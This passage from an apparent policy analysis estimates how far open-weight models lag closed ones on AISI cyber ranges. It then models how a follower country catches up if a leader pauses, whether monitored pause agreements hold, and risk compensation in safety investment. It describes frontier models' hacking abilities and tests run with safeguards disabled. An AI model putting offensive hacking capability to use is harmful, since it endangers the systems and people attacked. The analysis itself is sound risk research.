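Estimates also disagree because they start or end the count on different dates. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October but published the weights on 4 November. On Raschka's index, the lag is 52 days counting to the launch and 64 counting to the weights. Until the weights were published, people could use the model only through services that Moonshot could monitor, so the later date is the right one for someone worried about misuse. Closed models have more than one date too. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September and to the public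 on 13 October. A defender with such early access has nearly two weeks more than Raschka's method would count.

Laboratories also have unreleased models, and Raschka notes that they may have reached a given score earlier in private. DeepMind had Gopher for a year before anyone outside could have included it in a comparison. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 two months before releasing it, then Kimi was about four months behind Anthropic's research, though 64 days behind what Anthropic sold. The four-month figure is better for judging how far ahead the leading developer is, while the 64-day figure is closer to what most defenders experience, because they cannot use an unreleased model.

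A tester's effort also affects the result. AISI did not adapt its methods to the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. People can also keep augmenting a model they have downloaded, so it may reach a given level some time after its release, when nobody is testing it any more. AISI gave the closed models used for comparison a larger allowance of 50 million tokens per task, and this did not change the match.

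However, the same number of tokens costs much less with some models than with others. At advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 70 attempts would be 88%. Repeated attempts would not help with a step the model cannot do at all, but on tasks it sometimes completes, a lag measured at equal cost would be shorter than AISI's.

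Finally, many people who can download a model can't run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so its users must buy or rent expensive servers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched the frontier within a year. For a lone attacker without money, that may be a better estimate of the lag than 64 days, but a criminal group with a budget can rent the servers it needs.

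### Whether a lag survives a jump at the frontier

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the cyber range The Last Ones, and Anthropic restricted access to it so that defenders could prepare. OpenAI, also a closed developer, caught up within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed the range in two of ten runs, compared with three for Mythos Preview, and did better on some other tasks. That is too little time to copy a rival's model and train a new one, so OpenAI had probably made the same progress independently.

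The measured lag of open-weight models did not change, because it measures how long ago closed models reached the same level. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched the closed models of February, so its lag would have been four months even if Mythos Preview had never existed. Yet an attacker limited to open-weight models had fallen much further behind in what they could do. A forecaster should therefore look at the difference in scores as well as the lag. AISI warned in July that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the gains of April.

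At that point, a simple forecast was that open-weight models would reach the April level between August and November 2026, if the lag of 4 to 7 months held. But if those models kept improving at their old pace, they would need extra time to cover a jump at the frontier. Epoch AI, in an analysis of whether people had exaggerated Mythos's abilities, estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Adding those seven months would delay the catch-up to between March and June 2027.

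Kimi K3.1 Pro's results favour the first forecast. Its weights came out in November, and it performed about as well on AISI's cyber ranges as Mythos 5, which Epoch AI describes as only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in hacking tests. Open-weight models therefore seem to have made the jump within six to seven months, which is at the slow end of the first forecast's range but well ahead of the second forecast.

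That calculation also casts doubt on the lag of four and a half months in the December comparison. That lag is measured from Mythos 5 in June, but ten attempts per range could not have distinguished Mythos 5 from a slightly weaker model. If Mythos Preview would have done about as well on the new ranges, closed models reached Kimi's level in April, and the lag was six to seven months. AISI's conclusion that the gap broadly held is consistent with either figure, but the claim that the gap had narrowed since 2025 fits the shorter one better.

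Other evidence for a steady lag is mixed. On Epoch AI's hacking index, GLM-5.3 was still below both April models in mid-October, about six months after they appeared. That is consistent with a lag of up to seven months, but it suggests that the catch-up was neither early nor uniform. The catch-up was also a single jump. Moonshot could have released its model three months later for business reasons, and the data would then have favoured a longer lag.

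Jumps make the measurements less reliable. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 saturated AISI's tests, scoring so high that the tests could no longer measure how good they were. A follower can then appear to have caught up simply because the leader can't score any higher. AISI responded by building harder ranges, so its estimates for July and December come from different tests. Nobody has run all the older models on the new ranges, so a change of a month or two in the lag could come from the change of test.

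A second jump will allow another comparison of the forecasts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into Zero Energy in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had the hacking safeguards disabled, as in its earlier tests of American models. If the lag of 4 to 7 months holds, an open-weight model should be able to do the same between April and July 2027, counting from AISI's report on 1 December, or somewhat earlier, counting from the release of GPT-6 Astra. Faisal reports that AISI expects the abilities of today's best closed models to reach open-weight models sometime in 2027. If no open-weight model solves Zero Energy until 2028, the steady lag after April 2026 will look more like luck than a rule.

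## A leader and follower model of capability spread between countries

Measured lags are backward-looking, but a government considering slowing its own AI industry needs to know how long a rival would take to catch up. The two figures can differ a lot. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), written just after Kimi K3 came out, put the best Chinese model 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But on the trend at the time, Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview 11 months after its announcement in April.

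Part of that difference came from Mythos Preview's jump ahead of the earlier trend. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, finds that a similar difference can arise without a jump if the leader stops.

### Catch-up after a halt

Let F be the leader's capability and F_B the follower's. Both run on an index from 0, when AI can fully automate software engineering, to 1, when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. The gap between them is G = F − F_B, and the follower advances at a speed of

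a + δG.

Here a is the progress the follower makes each month through its own research, and δ is the share of the gap it closes each month by learning from the leader, for example by copying algorithms. Gan calls the δG term diffusion.

If the leader halts when the gap is G₀, the gap shrinks at the follower's speed:

dG/dt = −a − δG.

The solution is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ.

Setting G to zero and solving for t gives the catch-up time, T*:

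T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a.

The ratio u compares the follower's progress from diffusion with its progress from its own research, both at the moment of the halt.

The raw lead is the time the follower would need to cover the gap if it kept its speed at the halt, or G₀/(a + δG₀). If it had been keeping pace with the leader until then, the raw lead equals the measured lag. The catch-up time is longer because the follower slows down as the gap, and with it the diffusion term, shrinks. Dividing one by the other gives

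T*/raw lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u.

This is close to 1 for a follower that does nearly all its own research, and it grows without limit as u rises.

Suppose the raw lead is six months and the catch-up time is 12 months. The ratio is then 2, so u is about 3.9 and δ is about 13% a month. The follower closes 69% of the gap in the first six months after the halt and takes another six months to close the remaining 31%. By the end, it is progressing at a fifth of its original speed.

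Both inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the group behind *AI 2027*. It estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months. It argues that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in America, so China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan uses the formula to calculate how much diffusion these estimates imply.

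| Raw lead | Catch-up time ÷ raw lead | u | Share of the follower's progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.0 | 15.8 | 94% |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 3.9 | 80% |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58% |

In the full model, a increases over time because computing power doubles every six months and better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. With a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up, δ is 10.6% a month and diffusion initially accounts for 81% of the follower's progress.

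### Slowing down without stopping

A leader that keeps moving at a steady speed ν adds to the gap while the follower reduces it:

dG/dt = ν − a − δG.

The gap therefore approaches (ν − a)/δ. If ν is at least a, this level is zero or more and the follower never overtakes the leader. If ν is smaller than a, the follower eventually overtakes, unless the leader reaches the end of the index first.

In the example above, the follower's own research runs at about 20% of the leader's original pace. If the leader slows to half its original speed, it keeps its lead permanently, but the gap shrinks from six months' worth of progress towards 2.2. The time the follower would need to catch up if the leader later stopped also falls, from 12 months towards 6.8. If the leader slows to a tenth of its original speed, it loses its lead after about 16 months.

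In the full model, the leader needs little research compute to stay ahead. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of the compute used, and that the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full-speed pace. The leader can match that pace with 1.7% of its usual research compute, or about 0.86% of its total compute, since research normally takes half of the total. If it uses only 0.5% of its total compute for research and a quarter for safety, it loses the lead after about 20 months. But a leader right at the threshold would have almost no time to respond if something went wrong, because the follower would be just behind it.

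### Safety as a stock of knowledge

Slowing down makes sense in this model only because safety research continues in the meantime. It builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which lowers the danger of the current model and of every later one. The hazard, meaning the chance per month of a catastrophe such as losing control of AI, is

[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

The term h(F) is the danger of having a model of capability F in use, and it lasts as long as the model is in use. The term k(F) × dF/dt is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause temporarily removes the second danger, but the danger from existing models continues, falling gradually as S grows.

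At full speed, going from 0 to 1 on the index takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan also takes from the AI Futures Project. The second half of the index takes only about the last three months but accounts for three-quarters of the total hazard. A year of safety research at the usual level, 5% of compute, adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. If the leader spent an extra year on safety before starting the climb, and its compute did not grow during that year, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 40%.

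That 40% is an input to the model. The AI Futures Project suggested it might be possible if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped that risk. Gan assigns the figure to a one-year pause and sets the productivity of safety research to match. The model therefore cannot provide independent evidence that a pause would help.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, acknowledges that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. That companion paper calculates how productive the research would have to be for a government to keep two promises, to cap monthly hazard at roughly 1% and to limit delay to a year so that a rival cannot catch up. To stay under the cap, safety knowledge must halve the hazard nearly six times before the final model arrives. This takes at least 17.2 months with every chip devoted to safety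 research, and the limit on delay allows 30 months in all. So if safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy could keep both promises.

### Pausing alone and pausing together

A government could lower the risk from its own country's AI while raising the risk for the world. The table shows Gan's results for different policies by the leader when the follower races. Gan assumes that the follower builds up safety knowledge at half the leader's full-speed rate, and that all danger ends when either country reaches the top of the index. Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

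| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe | From the leader's AI | From the follower's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% |
| Caps its own monthly hazard | 97% | 49% | 47% |
| Uses only older models for research | 87% | 51% | 36% |
| Limits capability research to 5% of compute and gives 25% to safety | 41% | 11% | 31% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves research compute to safety | 29% | 19% | 10% |

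With no follower, a cap on monthly hazard would reduce the leader's risk from 75% to 65%. But a cap slows the leader most near the top of the index, where each month is most dangerous. This gives the follower time to catch up, and during those months there are then two very dangerous AI programmes, one with much less safety knowledge. A rule that lets researchers use only older models has the same flaw. A pause at the beginning avoids this because the leader builds up safety knowledge while the hazard is low, then climbs quickly with the extra chips it has acquired.

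The AI Futures Project instead wants most of the delay to come late, when going too fast is riskier and more capable AI could make safety research more productive. Gan's calibration leaves out that gain in productivity, since it keeps the productivity of safety research the same at every level of capability. The ranking of policies could change if late research were much more productive, or if the follower were too far behind to catch up.

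If both countries pause for 12 months and continue safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls to 27%, only slightly below the 29% when the leader pauses alone. The main advantage of pausing together is that the pause can last longer, because the gap between the countries can stay the same. A leader that pauses alone loses its lead after 12 months. A mutual pause lowers the risk to 7% if it lasts 24 months and to 2.3% if it lasts 36.

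### The shrinking response window

These figures assume that neither country cheats. If the follower secretly resumed development, the leader would have to find out and restart before the follower caught up. The time available for this is the response window. At the start of the pause, it equals the catch-up time of 12 months, or less if restarting takes time.

The window shrinks even if both countries comply perfectly. Their AI stands still, so an inspector comparing their models would see no change in the gap. But both countries keep acquiring chips, so a secret programme that starts later can do more research each month. Research capacity doubles every year, which doubles a and halves u, so the simple formula's rough estimate of the catch-up time in the earlier example falls from 12 months to 8.2 after one year and 5.1 after two. The full model gives 8.61 and 5.74.

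Gan then asks when the two countries would keep an agreement. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances without being caught, it gets 3.2 and the country that waited gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0.

Suppose monitors would discover a secret programme at a rate of m per month, and that a discovery is useful only within a window of w months. The cheating country escapes detection with probability e^(−mw). If the monitors catch it, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

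e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0,

which means that m must be at least 0.383/w. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m can be at most 0.0556. Both conditions hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 |
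| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring good enough to deter cheating would cost more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this cutoff to month 31.8, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader takes two months to restart after a discovery, the cutoff comes earlier, at month 10.9.

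*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a similar effect among AI firms that see each other's new capabilities only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm that breaks an agreement build a larger lead before its rivals respond, which makes cheating more attractive.

Deterrence in Gan's sense is also weaker than the word suggests, because it requires only that cheating be unprofitable on average. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of detection is enough for that, so a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would require an m of about 0.19, roughly three and a half times the most that either country would pay.

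The agreement can last longer if it also commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader does, and inspectors verify this. In the simulation, this cuts the chance of catastrophe with a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk assumed in the payoffs, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has more to lose by cheating, so a window of 5.44 months is enough and the agreement remains supportable until month 25.5, even though the follower's catch-up time has not changed.

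Even 25.5 months is much shorter than some proposals require. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation rather than a prediction, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, including a five-year pause at the level of top human experts. The group recognises that chips accumulating during a pause could make progress very fast if the agreement collapsed. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the plan is to destroy any computing power built after the deal if the deal fails, using either kill switches controlled by the rival or data centres in third countries. This could remove much of the benefit of cheating late, but the rival would first have to discover the cheating.

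### How much followers really learn from leaders

The response window depends heavily on diffusion. The 81% share is inferred from two AI Futures Project estimates, the four-to-eight-month lead and the one-year catch-up. The lead estimate has some independent support. AISI's hacking tests showed a lag of 4 to 7 months for open-weight models, most of them Chinese, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* cites a British and American assessment that put Kimi K3 about six months behind. The catch-up estimate has no such support because no leader has ever halted.

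Gan tests what happens if the follower remains six months behind but does more of its own research.

| Share of the follower's progress from diffusion | Catch-up time at the start of the pause | Last month in which an agreement is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| None | 6.0 months | Never |

Spending on compute suggests that the share could be lower than 81%. In the model, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace, which under the model's square-root rule corresponds to 1.7% of the leader's compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent just over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would do its own research at 32% of the leader's pace. That falls between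 the 61% and 41% rows, so an agreement would last between about three and eight months. This is a rough check, since it compares three companies and not two countries, and Chinese researchers may use their compute more or less efficiently than Anthropic's do.

Epoch AI also examined how a developer with less compute can learn from one with more. Followers can copy methods quickly. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But leaders copy followers too, especially when followers publish their models. Distillation favours the follower more clearly. Based on what it calls patchy evidence, Epoch AI tentatively judges that distillation makes a tenfold compute disadvantage several times smaller without eliminating it.

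*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), whose author works at the AI company Zyphra, argues that Chinese laboratories would lose little if they could no longer train their models on answers from American ones. This training, called distillation, mostly gives a model a starting point. The largest gains come later, from training on tasks where a program checks the model's work. DeepSeek showed with an early version of its R1 model that this later training can work without distilled examples. Chinese companies could also pay human experts to write examples, as American companies do, but they distil because it is cheaper.

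Reliance on distillation seems to vary between companies, and a single δ for a whole country hides that variation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* analyzes data on Chinese laboratories' use of Claude. In that analysis, MiniMax accounts for over 13 million exchanges and Moonshot for 3.4 million, while DeepSeek's use was too small to matter much to its next model.

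If diffusion is strong, a slowdown in one country would also slow its rival. *America First* makes this case for the United States acting alone, but concedes that it is speculation. δ will remain a guess until someone measures what proportion of each foreign model's abilities derives from public American models, as the essay proposes.

Strong diffusion would also make secrecy valuable. Halving δ in Gan's full model lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. If the leader uses the extra time for a longer pause, the chance of catastrophe falls from 29% to 18%. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a stand-in for chip restrictions, adds only 1.3 months to the catch-up time.

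Secrecy has a larger effect on the lead if the leader does not pause. At full speed the gap settles at (ν − a)/δ, so halving the diffusion rate δ eventually doubles the gap, from six months to 12 in the earlier example. Anthropic, which competes with the companies these measures would restrict, argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by preventing distillation and the evasion of export controls. The lower end is plausible in the simple model if the measures halve δ, though half of the increase would take about ten months to appear. If Zyphra's researcher is right about distillation, the measures would achieve much less.

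A diffusion term that makes catch-up proportional to the gap implies that a country learns more the further behind it is. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib, 2003) compared this type of model with one in which a country with too little capital can fall further behind the leader. Data on productivity across countries from 1960 to 1995 favoured the second model. Chinese laboratories have stayed close enough to the frontier that this may not affect them, but the finding is a reason not to apply Gan's equation to countries with few chips or AI researchers.

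### What the countries want, and when the race ends

Most of the remaining inputs are judgements. The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of making AI safe, and offers its 18 months, 75% and 40% as examples. If the climb takes 36 months instead of 18, an agreement is supportable until month 19.1, almost the same as before, but a 36-month mutual pause then leaves a 10.3% chance of catastrophe, up from 2.3%.

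The payoffs matter much more, and they are not grounded in evidence. They are based on a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race and 10% if both pause, while the simulation gives 80% and 2.3%. When Gan puts the simulated risks into the payoffs, racing becomes so dangerous that a leader who catches the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than restart. The follower knows this, so monitoring cannot deter cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes restarting less dangerous, and the leader's threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. With these payoffs, an agreement can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the countries gain less from cooperating, and an agreement can be sustained for only the first few days.

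The payoffs also assume that the two countries are equally likely to win an open race. If the leader's chance is 55%, the follower gains less from cooperating and the date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leading and a trailing state, each of which weighs the harm from losing control of AI against what it expects from the race. Its choice depends on the size of the gap between them. Unlike the payoffs above, this model allows a state to pause even while its rival races, if it considers a catastrophe bad enough. Two such states would stay paused without monitoring, though each would first have to be convinced of the danger.

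It is also unclear what a country would gain by cheating. In the simulation, a leader that waits out the whole 36-month pause while the follower advances still reaches the top of the index first, at month 39.6, because a follower that has moved ahead has nobody to copy and its own research is slow. Gan nevertheless treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat. The response window matters if a temporary lead is itself dangerous, for example because the follower could use it to attack.

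The estimated risk depends most on the assumption that all danger ends when one country reaches the top level of capability, perhaps because it uses its AI to protect everyone. If the follower instead continues until it also reaches that level, the chance of catastrophe is 79% rather than 7% after a 24-month mutual pause, and 94% rather than 29% after a 12-month pause by the leader alone. A pause by the leader mainly makes its own AI safer, so in this case the follower eventually takes most of the risks that the leader avoided.

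Spreading safety knowledge to the follower then becomes one of the most effective policies in the model. If the follower's safety research is as productive as the leader's usual research, the risk falls from 94% to 62%. If the follower keeps its slower research but also adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the risk falls to 47%. Without a pause, the same sharing reduces the risk only from 99% to 94%, because at full speed the leader has little time to learn anything worth sharing.

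In this model, the leader loses nothing by sharing safety knowledge, because that knowledge does not help the follower build more capable AI. The AI Futures Project expects most real research to mix safety and capability, and suggests letting companies withhold details such as a model's architecture when they publish safety work. If the two are hard to separate, sharing safety research would also raise δ, and a leader worried about its lead would have a reason to keep some of it secret.

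## Whether developers adopt safer AI

Sharing safety knowledge lowers risk only if developers use it, and using it usually requires some sacrifice, known as the alignment tax. A developer may have to use computing power that could have gone into a more capable model, lose customers when the model refuses their requests, or accept months of delay for testing. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) point out in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* that the tax can also be close to zero. Few people would buy a self-driving car that was capable but unsafe, so its maker has to make it safe as well. Safety measures that customers want should spread like any other product improvement.

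Measures that mainly protect outsiders are harder to spread. Research could make them cheap enough that every developer adopts them, but when safety costs less, a developer can also use the savings to build more dangerous models.

### When cheaper safety does not lower risk

Modeling Cooperation, a research group, has built an interactive version of the Safety-Performance Tradeoff model, which Robert Trager developed with Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe. In the model, each competitor chooses a point on a curve that gives the highest performance it can reach at each level of safety. More performance brings a larger reward if nothing goes wrong, but makes a disaster more likely. A safety breakthrough raises the curve, so a firm that keeps its performance the same becomes safer, but it may choose more performance instead. Economists call this risk compensation,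 as when a driver goes faster because the car has seat belts. Competition strengthens the effect, because a firm that doesn't use the breakthrough to get ahead may lose to one that does.

Jensen and colleagues give equations for a closely related model. In a simplified version, two identical firms compete for a prize worth 1. Firm i chooses its performance pᵢ and wins with probability

qᵢ = pᵢ/(p₁ + p₂).

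The odds that it avoids causing a disaster are A to pᵢ, where A measures the quality of the available safety techniques. The chance that neither firm causes a disaster is therefore

σ = A/(A + p₁) × A/(A + p₂).

After a disaster nobody gets the prize, and each firm loses d. Firm i's expected payoff is

σqᵢ − (1 − σ)d.

Each firm chooses the performance that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other does. Setting the derivative to zero, and using the fact that identical firms make the same choice, gives the risk of disaster that each firm accepts:

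1/(2 + 4d).

A does not appear in this expression, so better safety techniques make no difference to the risk.

Suppose a disaster would cost each firm twice the value of the prize, so d is 2. Each firm then accepts a 10% risk, and the chance that at least one causes a disaster is 19%. If A is 9, both choose a performance of 1. If researchers then double A to 18 and neither firm changes its performance, the total risk falls to 10%. But each firm could gain by moving ahead of the other, so both raise their performance to 2 and the risk returns to 19%. Each still wins half the time, and its expected payoff is 0.025, the same as before the breakthrough. If both had agreed to stay at a performance of 1, each firm's expected payoff would have been 0.24.

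This changes if there is a practical limit to a firm's performance, which Modeling Cooperation calls a performance boundary. The table uses a limit of 3 and compares the firms above with careless ones, which lose only the prize in a disaster (d = 0).

| Quality of safety techniques (A) | Careful firms' performance | Total risk | Careless firms' performance | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 19% | 3 | 44% |
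| 18 | 2 | 19% | 3 | 27% |
| 27 | 3 | 19% | 3 | 19% |
| 54 | 3 | 10% | 3 | 10% |

The careful firms use the first threefold improvement entirely to increase performance, and become safer only after they reach the limit. The careless firms are at the limit from the start, so every improvement lowers their risk, although in the table they are never safer than the careful firms. Modeling Cooperation likewise concludes that safety improvements may help most when companies are not safety-conscious, and that small improvements may achieve little when companies are safety-conscious.

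The exact cancellation comes from the equations chosen here. In most settings, risk compensation offsets only part of a safety improvement. Modeling Cooperation notes that a breakthrough can raise total risk in the model, but only under restrictive assumptions that are very unlikely to hold in practice. The model also holds the performance boundary fixed. If safety research helped developers build more capable systems, the boundary would move out and some of the benefit would disappear.

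Risk compensation can occur even when a laboratory has no rival. *Notes on risk compensation* considers a single laboratory deciding how capable a system to deploy, and uses aeroplanes as an analogy. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early safety improvements therefore increased the number of accidents by making flying worthwhile. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because passengers gain little from reckless flying. The essay suggests that training AI models on human feedback may have had the same effect as the early aeroplane improvements, since it made models more reliable and so may have made laboratories comfortable releasing more capable ones.

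Researchers have measured risk compensation in drivers, and the evidence is especially strong for racing drivers, who can win by going slightly faster. Nobody has measured it in AI developers, and *Notes on risk compensation* does not estimate how large it would be. A forecaster who counts how many developers have adopted a safety technique should at least check whether those developers' models became safer or only more capable.

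### Cheaper computing power and subsidies

The full model of Jensen and colleagues adds the price of compute. Each firm buys an amount X and divides it between safety, X_s, and performance, X_p. Performance is p = B(X_p)^β, and the odds of avoiding a disaster are

s = A(X_s)^α × p^(−θ).

The exponents α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute, and B is a constant. The safety tax, θ, measures how much harder it is to keep a more capable system safe. If a firm multiplies its total compute by c and keeps the same split between safety and performance, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by c^(α − θβ).

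Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and compute becomes cheap enough for a firm to use four times as much. If θ is 0.5, the firm's odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 41%. If θ is 1.5, they fall by 29%, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. Cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller. Jensen and colleagues find that this condition also holds when identical firms choose their spending freely. Falling chip prices could therefore help or harm safety, depending on θ, which nobody has estimated for frontier AI.

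A government or a cloud company could also charge developers different prices for compute. In the model, a large enough subsidy to one firm can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because the other firms can no longer compete and the favoured firm can put its cheap compute into safety. A small subsidy may make a disaster more likely by intensifying the race. The researchers call a firm "safety-conscious" if it believes that safety is expensive to achieve and that it must therefore spend a lot on it. Subsidising a firm that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually reduces the risk of disaster, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more so often increases it.

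### Waiting to learn about the danger

A firm or a society can also reduce risk by adopting AI more slowly, but it gives up output in the meantime. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a potentially dangerous technology if it can learn about the danger by waiting.

The model economy has many sectors, such as education or finance, and each uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. With probability μ, the new technology will eventually cause a disaster. If it does, some sectors that use the technology can't give it up and suffer damage from then on. For example, schools might be unable to remove chatbots even after learning that the chatbots harm students. The damage is proportional to the technology's capability, because people can do more harm by misusing a more capable tool.

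If the technology is dangerous, the disaster arrives at a constant rate λ. Each year without one is therefore mildly reassuring, and μ falls according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

A sector should adopt the new technology when the gain from using it now exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it:

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

Here Q_N and Q_O are the output from the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, δ is the damage as a multiple of output, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. The square brackets contain the lasting loss to a sector that cannot switch back. The sector loses the old technology's output, and the damage from the new technology exceeds the new technology's output.

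The sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should adopt first. Others should follow as μ falls and the new technology's advantage grows. Adoption starts slowly, then speeds up once society is fairly sure no disaster is coming.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% initial chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half the sectors using the technology would then be stuck with it. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and society discounts the future at 4%. With these values, their formula gives the share of sectors that should have adopted the technology by each date.

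| Years | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

The faster-growing technology should start to spread earlier, after about nine years instead of 18, because it is soon much better than the old one. But it should take much longer to reach every sector, for two reasons. First, its potential damage also grows faster. The present value of a permanent yearly loss that grows at g_N is 1/(ρ − g_N) times the first year's loss, which is 71 times at 2.6% growth and 500 times at 3.8%. Second, most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future, so waiting a few years gives up only a small part of them.

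Private firms adopt too quickly in this model because they ignore some of the damage. In one of the paper's examples, firms count only the square root of the social damage, so those in the most dangerous sector count about 2.2 times output instead of five times. With the slower technology, firms would then adopt in every sector after about 31 years, 12 years too soon. They may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that AI disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, in which case the platforms would be among the first to adopt.

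A tax on each sector equal to the expected damage that the sector ignores would correct both problems, but a government would need to know that damage for every sector. A single tax rate slows adoption by all firms without changing the order in which they adopt. The authors therefore also consider barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a fixed date and leaving the rest free to choose.

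The result depends on what society can learn by waiting. In the model, knowledge accumulates at the same speed however many people use the technology. If people mainly learn about dangers by using AI, some early adoption would be worth the risk as an experiment. The modeled chance of a disaster also does not depend on capability, so 20 years without a disaster from weak systems lowers the estimated risk from much stronger ones. That seems too optimistic for AI, where a new system can have dangerous abilities that older ones lacked. However, Acemoglu and Lensman note that faster adoption could be best if regulation or other safeguards prevented misuse.

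### How the number of competitors matters

In both models, firms take too much risk partly because others bear some of the harm. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies how this excessive risk-taking depends on the number of firms. In the paper's model, firms compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe.

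If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Each firm expects to gain from AGI until the number of firms passes a critical level, after which they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. This could explain why some company leaders warn about AI while spending billions to build it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone.

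The critical number also determines whether giving firms more resources makes them safer. More resources always bring AGI sooner. They can also lower the risk of catastrophe when there are few firms, because each firm can do more safety work, but they raise the risk when there are many. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests combining policies that limit the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

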